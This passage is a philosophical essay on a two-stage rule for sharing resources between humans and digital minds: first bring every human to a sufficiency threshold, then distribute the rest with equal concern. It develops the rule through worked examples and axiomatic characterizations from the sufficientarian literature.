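# Guaranteeing every human a good enough life, then counting all minds equally

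## Digital minds, scarce resources and the idea of enough

A digital mind is a computer-based system that has, or might have, interests that matter morally for its own sake. Philosophers have started to ask how humans should share resources with such minds if they come to exist in large numbers. A digital mind might need only a small fraction of what a human needs to live equally well, so the same energy or money could do far more good if it went to digital minds. Someone who gave equal weight to the interests of humans and digital minds might then have to conclude that humans should get nothing.

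The two-stage rule avoids that conclusion without denying that digital minds matter. It first brings every human up to the level of a good enough life, called the threshold or the line, and then allocates whatever remains with equal concern for human and digital interests. The idea of a line that everybody should reach comes from sufficientarianism, a family of views in moral and political philosophy that give special importance to people having enough. Sufficientarians usually have poverty, health care or schooling in mind, where the claimants are human and can't quickly make many copies of themselves.

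### Why a digital mind could live on so little

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) adopts a common definition of moral status, under which an entity has moral status if and only if it or its interests matter morally, to some degree, for the entity's own sake. Kicking a stray dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas smashing a laptop wrongs its owner. Two beings can have the same moral status and still have a claim to different treatment. The paper's example is a life-saving therapy that perhaps ought to go to the younger of two patients because she stands to gain more from it. Few people would find that alarming in a hospital, but the same reasoning could consistently favor digital minds over humans, since the digital mind may nearly always stand to gain more.

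Shulman and Bostrom had explained why in an earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They use the word "super-beneficiary" for a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They prefer it to Robert Nozick's older and more pejorative "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from every sacrifice that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Super-beneficiaries need not have a higher moral status than humans, and Shulman and Bostrom call a being that does a "super-patient". A super-beneficiary's interests can count exactly as much as a human's and simply take few resources to satisfy.

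Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which a digital mind could reach this efficiency. Some depend on a particular theory of well-being, such as the possibility of pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. Another, a lower cost of living, depends on hardly any theory. They expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than the upkeep of a human brain and body, and virtual goods already tend to cost less than houses and cars. They imagine an energy budget that sustains either one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year, a total of 120 months. If a month of life is worth the same to a human and a digital mind, equal concern favours the digital minds by 120 to one.

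Copying would keep this advantage from shrinking as digital minds became better off. A tenth meal does a person less good than the first, but once the existing digital minds have what they need, the next unit of energy can support new ones, because software can be reproduced exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it. Shulman and Bostrom argue that this kind of population growth would make claims to public support "effectively insatiable". It could also push wages down towards what a machine needs to subsist, which may be too little for a human to survive on. Humans would then depend on public support when they had no hope of competing for it.

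Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. On their view, a mind that lives through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year has a thousand years' worth of well-being at stake. Running faster takes more hardware, so speed does not by itself make a year of experience cheaper, but it does increase the resources a single individual can benefit from. A digital mind with a billionaire's fortune could perhaps buy a thousand extra years of life this year, which a human billionaire cannot do.

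Once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity perish, unless humans were still useful. Shulman and Bostrom draw this conclusion without recommending it. Most people are not simple utilitarians, and many moral theories forbid taking someone's property merely because another being would benefit more from it. But the problem also arises in ordinary welfare policy. Suppose a state pays a universal basic income to offset unemployment caused by AI, and digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans. If everyone gets the same payment, a fast-growing digital population pushes it below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead adjusts payments to the benefit they bring, the money goes to the minds with the lowest living costs, because the amount that keeps a human alive for a day could keep a digital mind alive for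 a year.

Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this would take some combination of limiting digital reproduction and favouring humans, even over digital minds with equal moral status and greater need. The two-stage rule favours humans too, but only until every human has a good enough life.

### Which minds, and how many

None of this describes present technology. Whether any existing AI system has moral status is uncertain, and researchers disagree even about how to test for it. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for Rethink Priorities, says that current systems could have moral status only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet the requirements of those theories in some non-obvious way. Bostrom and Shulman, writing when GPT-3 was their example of a large model, seem more open to the possibility. They observe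 that many popular accounts of consciousness and moral status are consistent with some systems that already existed having a degree of both. But this is a weak claim, and the two assessments are closer than they sound.

Shiller also tries to estimate how many digital minds there will be. An AI system counts if it shows enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, an ability to act in a complex environment, a capacity to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system could show all five without having any interests that matter morally, so Shiller is estimating the number of candidates for moral status. Shiller makes a separate forecast for each use, such as virtual friends, researchers and robot assistants, and then adds the forecasts up.

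| Year | Shiller's median | Shiller's mean | Shiller's high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 8.0 billion | 63 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

The high estimate is based on every use reaching the upper end of its range at once. The mean is far above the median because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous numbers of AI workers and simulated people living in virtual worlds. Shiller warns that the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude.

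These figures have a further limitation for a question about scarce resources. They depend on what human customers want, and each person wants only a limited number of virtual friends. Shiller says that AI agents free to pursue their own ends might reproduce, possibly in very large numbers, if no regulation stopped them, and that the model leaves this out. Yet copying is what makes the conflict Shulman and Bostrom describe so severe. A median of 1.3 billion in 2050 is therefore a poor guide to how many claimants a lasting rule would have to deal with.

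### Having enough

Much of the modern debate about sufficiency goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1987 essay "Equality as a Moral Ideal". Frankfurt argued that economic equality has no moral importance in itself, but that it matters morally whether each person has enough. If everyone did, it would be "of no moral consequence" whether some had more than others. On his account, a person has enough money when she is content with having no more than she has, or when it would be reasonable for her to be. Later sufficientarians usually define "enough" by well-being or capabilities (what a person is able to do and be) rather than money.

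Frankfurt's position is easiest to understand by comparison with its rivals. *Enough Is Too Much*, by Knight, uses a scale of well-being on which 100 is enough. Suppose one person is at 60 on this scale, another at 110 and a third at 1,000. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) summarises utilitarianism as the view that an action is right if and only if it maximises happiness minus suffering. The version relevant here, total utilitarianism, holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Given a choice between three more points for the person at 1,000 and two more for the person at 60, a total utilitarian chooses the three. A prioritarian, who holds that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, may well choose the two.

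Prioritarianism gives humans some protection against super-beneficiaries, but no guarantee. A human who loses resources becomes worse off, so benefits to that person count for more. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that economic pressure could lead owners to delete digital minds as soon as a better edition came out. Those short-lived minds might be among the worst off of all, and so have a strong claim to resources that would lengthen their lives.

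Neither view needs a line at 100, but sufficientarianism depends on one. *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer 2021) sets out the theses that philosophers have used to describe the line's role since Paula Casal's 2007 critique. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to reach the threshold, so raising the person at 60 to 100 matters in a way that giving forty more points to the person at 1,000 does not. Frankfurt added the negative thesis that equality and priority no longer matter once everyone has reached the threshold. On that view, if the person at 60 were raised to 100, nobody would have grounds to object to the gap between 110 and 1,000.

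Many critics find that indifference hard to accept, especially when the gap comes from inherited advantage or discrimination. In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, Shields (2012) proposed a milder alternative, the shift thesis, which holds that reasons for giving people further benefits change at the threshold but do not vanish. Someone who accepts it can still see a reason to help the person at 110 before the person at 1,000, though this reason is weaker than the reason to help the person at 60, or different in kind.

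A sufficientarian also has to decide how much reaching the threshold matters when it competes with other aims. The strongest view gives it lexical priority, which means that no gain in another aim can make up for any loss in this one. If the threshold is 100, lifting one person from 99 to 100 outranks any benefit, however large, to any number of people already above the threshold. Knight reports that most sufficiency theorists, including Roger Crisp and Robert Huseby, accept lexical priority, but argues that they should not. Knight's alternative, weighted sufficientarianism, gives reaching the threshold extra but finite weight.

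Knight also distinguishes Frankfurt's view, which makes having enough the only goal of distribution, from what Knight calls standard sufficientarianism, which puts that goal first but lets other goals govern what happens afterwards. A two-stage rule requires the second view because its second stage follows a different goal.

### Putting the rule together

The two-stage rule gives lexical priority to bringing humans up to the threshold, then distributes the remaining resources by a principle of equal concern. If that principle is total utilitarianism, the remainder goes wherever it produces the most well-being, often to super-beneficiaries. A prioritarian would give more of it to the worse off. Humans still count in this second stage, on the same terms as everyone else. The rule has the structure of standard sufficientarianism, except that the guarantee covers only humans. A digital mind in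 misery can therefore be helped only with what is left after the guarantee is met.

The nearest precursor in print is probably a short passage in Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions*. They hold that all of humanity should have a significant slice of the gains if the arrival of advanced AI goes well. They list three minimum levels and call the case for each plausible, but weaker than the one before. First, everybody should have access to at least a "fantastically good life", including the option of developing into something beyond human. Second, each person should get at least a quadrillionth of the universe's reachable resources, provided that no extraterrestrials have a claim on them. Third, incumbent humanity should control a significant fraction of all accessible natural resources and wealth, for example 10 percent, and this should be broadly distributed. Bostrom and Shulman propose these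 levels very tentatively and say they are not ready to endorse them with confidence.

The two levels expressed in numbers are very far apart. With about eight billion people alive, a quadrillionth each comes to eight millionths of the total, or 0.0008 percent. Ten percent is 12,500 times as much. (A compromise that the same pair discuss elsewhere, with 0.01 percent for humans and the rest for super-beneficiaries, falls in between.)

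Only the fantastically good life is a threshold. It specifies how well a person lives and leaves open how many resources that takes, so if good lives come to need fewer resources, more is left for everyone else. The quadrillionth and the 10 percent are fixed shares of all resources. The kind of life a share can buy depends on the size of the total and on prices, and humans keep the whole share even if a small part of it would be enough. Bostrom and Shulman think the case is strongest for the threshold, which is somewhat encouraging for the two-stage rule, although "fantastically good" is a much higher standard than "good enough" in ordinary speech.

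Unlike the two-stage rule, the passage neither gives the minimum levels lexical priority nor requires equal concern in dividing what is left. The same list of propositions also calls for help for nonhuman animals, great weight on reducing severe suffering, and a future in which superintelligent digital minds thrive. The two-stage rule joins a guarantee that sufficientarians developed with human societies in mind to a second stage that answers Shulman and Bostrom's worry about digital minds. None of the works named here defends the combination.

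## The two-stage rule stated exactly

The two-stage rule is a way of ranking options, where an option is a full account of how well every human and every digital mind would live if somebody divided the resources in a particular way. Let wᵢ stand for the lifetime welfare of individual i, and θ for the threshold. The shortfall of a human i is

sᵢ = max(0, θ − wᵢ)

so anyone at or above the line has a shortfall of zero. Digital minds have no shortfall in this sense, however badly they live, because the line protects only humans.

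The rule also needs a shortfall measure, S, and an impartial ranking, E. S turns the list of human shortfalls into an overall assessment of how far humans are from having enough. E compares whole options, and under E it makes no difference whether a given level of welfare belongs to a human or to a digital mind. Option x ranks at least as high as option y if and only if one of these conditions holds:

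- S(x) is smaller than S(y).
- S(x) equals S(y), and x ranks at least as high as y under E.

The rule gives S lexical priority over E, meaning that E matters only between options that tie on S. No gain to digital minds can therefore make up for a rise in human shortfall. S depends only on human shortfalls and treats all humans alike. It is lowest when every human has enough, and it never rises when a human's shortfall falls. With the line at 100, raising a human from 100 to 1,000 leaves S unchanged.

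The second stage starts when options tie in the first, which can happen while some humans still lack enough. The informal version of the rule (lift every human to the line, then share out the rest) leaves this out. Suppose a woman's illness keeps her at the same low level whatever anyone spends on her. Her shortfall is the same in every option, so under most measures it gives no reason to withhold resources from others, and E can govern the remainder once the other humans reach the line.

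If E is total utilitarianism, it ranks outcomes by the sum of wᵢ over all humans and digital minds. The next unit of resources would therefore go to a human if a human would gain more from it than any digital mind would.

### Ten humans and a thousand units

Suppose there are ten humans and a large population of digital minds, all starting from zero welfare, and the line is at 100 points. Each human gains 10 points from each of their first 10 units of resources, which brings them exactly to the line, and 1 point from each unit after that. Digital minds gain 50 points from every unit, however many they receive, because new copies can always use more.

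With 1,000 units to divide, a total utilitarian with no first stage would give everything to digital minds and produce 50,000 points of welfare, because each unit adds 50 points for a digital mind and only 10 for even the poorest human. The two-stage rule first gives humans 100 units, ten each, which brings all of them to the line. If E is total utilitarianism, the other 900 units go to digital minds. Humans then get 1,000 points and digital minds get 45,000, so total welfare is 4,000 points, or 8 percent, lower than it would be without the guarantee.

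The second stage counts everyone's interests equally and gives each unit to whoever would gain most from it. Humans get nothing further at this stage because the next unit would bring a human 1 point and a digital mind 50. If humans above the line gained 60 points per unit instead, they would get all 900 units.

### Measuring shortfall when resources run short

With 1,000 units, every reasonable shortfall measure leads to the same division, because there is enough to bring all ten humans to the line. The choice of measure matters when there isn't enough, for example when there are only 80 units. Bringing all ten humans to the line takes 100, so digital minds get nothing, and what each human gets depends on the shortfall measure S.

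| Shortfall measure | How it divides 80 units | Resulting human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Counting heads | 10 units each to eight humans | Eight at 100, two at 0 |
| Total shortfall | Any division that gives no human more than 10 units | Any pattern up to 100 each that adds up to 800 |
| Priority to the worst off | 8 units each | All ten at 80 |

With a headcount, S is the number of humans below the line. The 80 units can bring at most eight people up to it, and doing so leaves two people with nothing.

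Under total shortfall, S is the sum of all the sᵢ. Each unit reduces that sum by 10 points whichever human below the line receives it, so the sum ends at 200 whether two people are 100 short or ten people are 20 short. Those outcomes tie on S, so the choice between them depends on E. They also tie if E is total utilitarian, because every division produces 800 points of welfare. A prioritarian E ranks giving each person 8 units highest.

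Priority to the worst off compares the largest shortfall in each option, then the second largest if those are equal, and so on. This S is a list of shortfalls rather than a single number, and the smaller S is the one with the smaller shortfall at the first place the lists differ. The even division has the smaller S because its largest shortfall is 20 points, compared with 100 when two people get nothing.

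Going down the whole list matters. Suppose we compared only the largest shortfall, and the incurably ill woman from earlier stayed at zero in every option. The largest shortfall would always be 100, so all options would tie. Under a total utilitarian E, every unit would then go to digital minds, and nine humans who could have had good lives would get nothing.

The measure also affects how much digital minds receive. With 89 units, counting heads still brings eight humans to the line, and the 9 units left over cannot bring up another, so all ways of using them tie on S. Total utilitarianism then gives them to digital minds, who gain 450 points of welfare, rather than to a human at zero, who would gain 90. Under total shortfall or priority to the worst off, all 89 units go to humans.

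All this assumes that digital minds only consume resources. If spending 10 of the 80 units on digital workers produced 30 new units for humans, humans would have 100 units and every human could reach the line. Because the rule ranks outcomes, its first stage would then favour running the digital workers, purely because this helps humans.

### The inverted priority objection

The two people at zero in the table illustrate a well-known complaint about counting heads. Shields gives a starker case, with one person at 99, another at 1 and the line at 100. We can give either 1 more point to the first person or 98 more to the second. If we count heads, we should give the single point, because only that brings anyone to the line. Critics call this inverted priority, because the people closest to having enough come before the people who have least.

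Digital minds make this problem worse. Suppose one human is at 90, another is at 0, and 9 units are left to divide. Counting heads gives 1 unit to the person at 90, which lifts them to the line at 100. The remaining 8 units can't lift the other person to the line, so they no longer affect the count, and a total utilitarian second stage gives them to digital minds. In a purely human society, nobody so efficient at turning resources into welfare would compete for those units. Priority to the worst off gives all 9 units to the person at 0, and both humans end at 90.

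Knight argues that the objection succeeds against Frankfurt's aim of maximising the number of people who have enough, but not against the standard view, whose aim is to provide enough "or as close to enough as is possible". Someone with that aim has a reason to help the person at 1 even though she will never reach 100. Knight admits that "as close as possible" is hard to pin down. Crisp and Huseby interpret it by giving priority, below the line, to those furthest from it. Minimising total shortfall is another interpretation, and it escapes Shields's case easily, since 98 points of shortfall removed is more than 1. (A separate objection, that it is excessive to put any shortfall measure lexically first, applies to all of them.)

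Timmer (2021) still defends counting heads. *Thresholds in Distributive Justice* argues that a headcount principle gives a reason to prefer options in which more people reach the line, and that critics confuse this with letting that reason override every other. Timmer thinks Shields's case counts only against letting it override the others. Timmer also argues that if having enough is valuable in itself, an option in which someone reaches the line must be better in at least one respect. If the line is at 10, a sufficientarian can, on Timmer's view, prefer that two people have 10 and 7 rather than 9 and 8, because reaching the line is worth a small loss to the other person, and still prefer 9 and 8 to 10 and 1.

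This seems right as a defence of the principle, but it helps the two-stage rule less than it might appear to. Timmer also allows a version in which the headcount only breaks ties. If total shortfall comes first, the 80-unit case still ends with eight humans at the line and two at zero, because total shortfall is the same for all of those divisions and so the headcount decides. A headcount can be harmless as a tie-breaker only if the measure applied before it already favours the worst off.

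Timmer's example of a good use for headcounts is an emergency in which nobody below the line will survive, so it makes sense to save as many people as possible. Headcounts are a poor fit for a line at a good enough life, because a life at 80 is far better than a life at 0 even though both fall below the line.

### A threshold and a fixed share

Giving humans a fixed share of all resources avoids the question of how to measure shortfall. Here, that share is the 0.01 percent that Shulman and Bostrom discuss as a compromise, divided evenly among the example's ten humans. The threshold columns assume a total utilitarian second stage.

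| Total resources | Human units under the threshold | Welfare per human | Human units under a 0.01% share | Welfare per human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 190 |

The two guarantees are the same when there are a million units, because 0.01 percent of a million is the 100 units that ten humans need. With 1,000 units, 0.01 percent is a tenth of a unit, so each human gets a hundredth of a unit, which is far too little to live on. With ten million units, humans get 900 more than they need. Those 900 units raise human welfare by 900 points, but would have raised digital minds' welfare by 45,000.

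No fixed percentage works for every total. Bringing everyone to the line takes 100 units, so for any total R above 100 units, the share needed is 100/R, which is 10 percent of a thousand units and 0.001 percent of ten million. Picking a percentage in advance therefore means guessing how rich the future will be.

A fixed share and a threshold also divide losses differently. If the total falls from 1,000 to 500 units, a fixed share halves what each side receives. Under the threshold, humans keep their 100 units and digital minds drop from 900 to 400. Digital minds bear any further loss until only 100 units remain. In return, they receive the whole increase when the total grows. A fixed share is easier to administer because it requires an estimate of total resources but no judgement about anybody's welfare.

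### What the axioms prove

Economists have studied rules of this kind through axioms, conditions that a ranking of options might meet. A characterization theorem proves that a ranking meets a list of axioms if and only if it has a particular form, so anyone who rejects the ranking must reject at least one of the axioms. The theorems below concern a fixed set of people, though some of the same economists also compare populations of different sizes.

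In *Sufficientarianism*, Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022) measure welfare on a scale from 0 to 1 and write an option as a list a = (a₁, …, a_T), with one number for each of T people. They prove that a complete and transitive ranking is a head count, with some line between 0 and 1, if and only if it meets four axioms. Below, ≻ means "is better than" and ≿ means "is at least as good as".

- **Monotonicity.** If somebody is better off in a than in b and nobody is worse off, then a ≿ b.
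- **Separability.** If a person has the same welfare in both options, changing it by the same amount in both doesn't change how they rank.
- **Prioritarian threshold.** There is a level β, above 0 and below 1, such that (β, …, β) ≻ b whenever one person in b is below β and all the others share a common level, however high.
- **Absolute individual improvement.** If a ≻ b, and one person t who was below 1 in a rises to 1, the changed option is still at least as good as b whatever happens to t in b. In symbols, (1, a₋ₜ) ≿ (b′ₜ, b₋ₜ), where a₋ₜ is the list of everyone else's welfare.

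Total utilitarianism violates absolute individual improvement, though the condition looks harmless. Let a be (0.8, 0.3) and b be (0.2, 0.6), so a has the larger sum, 1.1 against 0.8. Then raise the first person to 1 in a and to 0.9 in b. The sums become 1.3 and 1.5, so b's is now larger. A head count can't reverse in this way, because a person at 1 is above any line and so counts at least as much in a as in b.

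Alcantud and colleagues present the theorem as an analysis of sufficientarianism and say that it can equally serve as grounds for rejecting the view. They also show that counting heads conflicts with the Pigou–Dalton condition, a standard principle of equality that favours transfers from a better-off to a worse-off person as long as the two don't change places. This conflict is the inverted priority objection in algebraic form. Suppose the line is at 1/2, one person is at 5/8, another is at 0 and everyone else is at 1. A transfer of 1/4 from the first person to the second leaves them at 3/8 and 1/4. This is an improvement under the Pigou–Dalton condition but a loss when counting heads, because the donor falls below the line.

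The prioritarian threshold axiom already contains a special level, β, but Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, derive the division between enough and not enough from axioms that mention no threshold. In their model, people receive bundles of goods such as food and clean water, and no scale of welfare is given in advance. They prove that four conditions together characterize counting heads: the ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies separability, symmetry (exchanging bundles between people makes no difference), and a new axiom called sufficientarian judgment.

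Sufficientarian judgment applies when everybody holds the same bundle b and changing Alice's bundle to a would make society worse off. It requires that, after Alice's change, no change to Bob's bundle can make society better off. In symbols, aᵢb is the allocation in which person i has a and everyone else has b, and cⱼ(aᵢb) is that allocation with person j's bundle replaced by c. If b ≻ aᵢb, then aᵢb ≿ cⱼ(aᵢb) for every bundle c and every person j other than i.

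The core of the proof is an argument by contradiction. Suppose there are three bundles of different value: good, middling and bad. Everyone starts with the middling bundle, and then Alice is moved to the bad one. Society is now worse off, so by sufficientarian judgment, moving Bob up to the good bundle gains nothing. But by separability, the value of Bob's move can't depend on what Alice has, and the move is always a gain. This contradiction means that bundles can have at most two grades. Since it also doesn't matter who holds which grade, the only thing left to compare is how many people have the higher one.

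Chambers and Ye describe the axiom of sufficientarian judgment as very strong, and the running example shows why someone might reject it. Everyone starts at 80, the line is at 100, and Alice then falls to 60. Under total shortfall, raising Bob from 80 to 100 is still a gain, even though Alice is now worse off than Bob. The axiom rules that gain out. Most people would probably accept the gain and give up the axiom, and with it the argument for counting heads.

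*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, July 2026) gives a theory of thresholds that can be met in alternative ways. It separates the question of who has enough from the question of whom to help first. A grading rule gives each person a 1 if she has enough and a 0 if she doesn't. A person's situation is a combination of levels of several capabilities, such as health and education, and the threshold can be a set of alternative combinations. Level 3 in health with level 1 in education might be enough, and so might level 2 in both. A person gets a 1 if she meets or exceeds every level in at least one of the combinations in the set.

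Basili and colleagues set aside rules under which it is impossible for everyone to have enough, or impossible for everyone to lack it. They prove that any other grading rule has this form if and only if it meets three axioms. Isotony means that higher capability levels never lower a grade. Separability means that each person's grade depends only on their own situation. Symmetry means that if people exchange situations, their grades move with them, so the same threshold applies to everyone. Their example of a rule that separability excludes gives a person a 0 whenever somebody else in the same society has at least as much of everything and more of something. That rule meets symmetry, but it compares people with one another instead of with a standard.

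They then measure each person's shortfall as the number of steps to the nearest threshold combination, and show that a ranking of the resulting lists of shortfalls minimises total shortfall if and only if it meets three conditions. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who has which shortfall. Strong antitony means that reducing anyone's shortfall is a strict improvement if nobody else's grows. (Counting the people below the line violates this condition, since raising someone from 0 to 90 doesn't change the count.) Restricted translation invariance means that adding the same list of extra shortfalls to both options leaves their order unchanged (d ≿ d′ implies d + z ≿ d′ + z). Under this last condition, each step of shortfall counts the same for someone nearly at the line as for someone who has almost nothing, which is why minimising total shortfall doesn't favour any division of the 80 units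 over another.

Priority to the worst off follows when a form of Hammond equity replaces anonymity and translation invariance. This axiom applies when two options differ only in the shortfalls of two people, and each of them has the largest shortfall of all in a different option. It supports the option whose two shortfalls lie inside the range of the other option's two. Shortfalls of 60 and 50 are then preferable to 70 and 0, although they add up to 110 instead of 70. Someone who thinks that reducing the worst shortfall by 10 points doesn't justify raising the total by 40 has a reason to prefer ranking options by total shortfall, or by a rule in between.

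### A formal model of both stages

These theorems concern who has enough and how to compare shortfalls, and have no second stage. *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) comes closest to the whole two-stage rule. Its ranking first compares the sum of g(wᵢ) − d over everyone below the line. If those sums are equal, and only then, it compares the sum of g(wᵢ) − c over everyone at or above the line. The function g converts welfare into moral value. It rises with welfare, but more and more slowly below the line, so an extra point adds more moral value when it goes to someone at 10 than to someone at 90. The constant d is at least as high as g ever gets below the line, so each person below the line adds a negative amount to the first sum. The constant c matters mainly when comparing populations of different sizes.

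If d is higher than it has to be, each person below the line carries a fixed penalty plus a penalty for the size of the shortfall. This gives Timmer's suggestion an exact form. In the running example, let the penalty for each human below the line be 16 + sᵢ²/100, which fits the definition given by Bossert and colleagues. With 80 units, giving everyone 8 leaves ten people 20 points short, for a penalty of 20 each and 200 in all. Bringing eight people to the line leaves two who are 100 short, for a penalty of 116 each and 232 in all. Bringing five people to 100 and giving the other five 6 units each, which leaves them at 60, has a lower total penalty of 160, though this division is not the best one under either a head count or priority to the worst off. Raising d makes the fixed penalty dominate and brings the ranking closer to a head count, so Bossert and colleagues treat Frankfurt's view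 as a limiting case of theirs.

One of their axioms, absolute priority, expresses the order of the two stages. If the people below the line fare better in u than in v, then u is better overall, whatever the welfare of those at or above it. If the people below the line fare equally well in both, the welfare of the others decides the ranking. Under another axiom, strong Pareto, an option is strictly better whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. A head count alone violates this axiom, because raising a person from 100 to 1,000 doesn't change the count. The second sum in their ranking makes it satisfy strong Pareto, and E does the same for the two-stage rule. If E itself satisfies strong Pareto, then even when S is a head count, a gain to anybody that leaves nobody else worse off either lowers S, or leaves S unchanged and improves the option under E.

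The models differ in who can appear in the first stage. Bossert and colleagues draw one line for everyone, so their second sum can safely leave out anyone below it. In the two-stage rule, a digital mind at 10 cannot appear in the first stage, so E has to include it or its interests would not count at all.

### The axiom that a humans-only line breaks

Take one human and one digital mind, with the line at 100. In option x, the human is at 60 and the digital mind is at 150. Option y swaps these levels. Anonymity across all minds requires the two options to be equally good. A total utilitarian E also ranks them equally, since both add up to 210. But the human shortfall is 40 in x and zero in y, so the two-stage rule ranks y strictly higher.

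Anonymity holds for exchanges between two humans or between two digital minds, and it holds without restriction inside E. It fails only when a human and a digital mind exchange levels and this changes human shortfall. In the framework of Bossert and colleagues, absolute priority also fails, because it too applies to everyone. If a digital mind falls from 90 to 10 while a human rises from 100 to 1,000, this affects nobody's claim to the guarantee, and the change is an improvement under total utilitarianism.

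For the grading rules of Basili and colleagues the broken axiom is symmetry. To keep digital minds out of the first stage, a grading rule would have to give them a 1 in every situation. A human at 60 then gets a 0 and a digital mind at 60 gets a 1, and the grades don't move when the two exchange places. Isotony and separability survive. (The rule also violates the background assumption that it must be possible for everyone to lack enough.)

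Alcantud and colleagues derive anonymity from their four axioms rather than assuming it, so a count of humans alone must break one of the four. It breaks the prioritarian threshold axiom. Suppose a single digital mind is below β and everyone else is above it. The axiom requires this to be strictly worse than having everyone at β, but the number of humans at or above β is the same in both cases. The count meets the other three axioms.

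An example from Chambers and Ye shows how small the formal change is. To show that their theorem needs symmetry, they describe a weighted head count that meets all their other conditions. Each person who has enough adds a positive weight λᵢ to the total, and the weights can differ between people. If each human has a weight of 1 and each of m digital minds has a weight of 1/(m + 1), all the digital minds together weigh less than one human. The ranking is then a two-stage rule with head counts at both stages. It first compares how many humans have enough and, if those numbers are equal, how many minds of any kind do. Each digital mind's weight falls with every new copy, from one eleventh of a human's when there are ten digital minds to about a billionth when there are a billion.

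## Why guarantee humans and not every mind

Under the two-stage rule, a human at 60 has a claim that a digital mind at 60 lacks. Anyone who defends the rule has to explain why. Digital minds' low living costs make a guarantee for them cheaper, so those costs don't explain the difference. Shulman and Bostrom discuss several more promising reasons, but they offer them to support some protection for humans, not this particular rule.

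### A compromise that costs each side little

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- Policy A gives all resources to humans.
- Policy B gives all resources to super-beneficiaries.
- Policy C gives 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans.

They reckon that C is about 99.99 percent as good as B for a total utilitarian. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be more than 90 percent as good as A, because an economy of digital minds would be much richer than today's. Making C more likely, and A and B less likely, therefore seems attractive before anyone knows which side will prevail. It hedges against moral error, gives something to people with different moral views, and could prevent a fight.

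The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that, in general, agents with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. Suppose humans and super-beneficiaries fight, the loser gets nothing, and both sides care only about their expected gains. Humans should prefer C to fighting unless their chance of winning is above 90 percent, and super-beneficiaries should prefer it unless their chance is above 99.99 percent.

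This argument makes two empirical assumptions, that total wealth will be vast and that a tiny part of it will nearly satisfy human wants. If humans hold all the world's wealth today, total wealth must grow ten-thousandfold before a 0.01 percent share would leave them no poorer than they are now. Shulman and Bostrom expect growth of many orders of magnitude, so this requirement would not discourage them.

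The premise about wants is harder to defend. Suppose humans get a value of x/(x + k) from resources x, where k is the amount needed to provide half of everything they could want. This value approaches 1 as x grows, and policy C becomes 90 percent as good for humans as A when total wealth, W, reaches about 90,000k. Suppose instead that the value is ln(x/s), where s is the amount needed for all humans to barely subsist. Each doubling of resources then adds the same value, a common assumption in economics. Policy C is then worth 1 − ln(10,000)/ln(W/s) as much as A, which reaches 90 percent only when W is 10⁴⁰ times s. If value is proportional to resources, C is worth 0.01 percent of A however rich the world becomes. The 90 percent figure is therefore plausible if human wants have a ceiling, but doubtful if they only become less urgent.

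The Effective Altruism Forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom don't spell out this step. It also notes that Bostrom's earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" raised the possibility of new and expensive ways for humans to reach very high well-being. "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" and "Astronomical Waste" are both tentative, so they don't contradict each other outright.

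Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that billionaires could earn roughly $800 billion a year without touching their capital, and that they give away roughly $50 billion, or about 6 percent of that. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that greater wealth won't much increase the share people spend on altruistic ends, especially if technology gives them more ways to spend money on themselves. It is even weaker evidence that human wants have no limit, because billionaires may keep money for control or status without living any better.

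The two-stage rule doesn't need the 90 percent figure, since it guarantees what humans need for a good enough life, not most of what they want. But it does depend on the premise about wealth. In the running example, the guarantee lowers total welfare by 0.008 percent when there are a million units to divide, 8 percent when there are 1,000, and 40 percent when there are 200. A total utilitarian might willingly give up 0.008 percent to avoid a conflict, but someone who expects to win the conflict has no such reason to give up 40 percent. Compromise therefore supports a guarantee for humans in a very rich world, while lexical priority requires one in a poor world too.

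Forethought describes a compromise on a larger scale, in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia and total utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach. Each group gets nearly everything it wants because people with common-sense values have little use for distant galaxies. Forethought thinks such gains are much less likely if both sides value resources in direct proportion to their amount, however distant in space or time.

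Even a successful bargain would not explain why the guarantee covers only humans. Shulman and Bostrom mention that wages may fall too low to support obsolete digital minds, not just humans. An obsolete digital mind does not benefit from newer ones controlling 99.99 percent of everything, and it has as much reason as a human to want a guaranteed minimum. It may have no bargaining power, but by then a human may have none either. Shulman and Bostrom warn that sharing things out by bargaining power comes perilously close to "might makes right".

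### Uncertainty about minds and populations

We know that humans have interests that matter, but we don't know whether digital minds do. A guarantee for humans could guard against letting people die for the sake of machines that have no interests.

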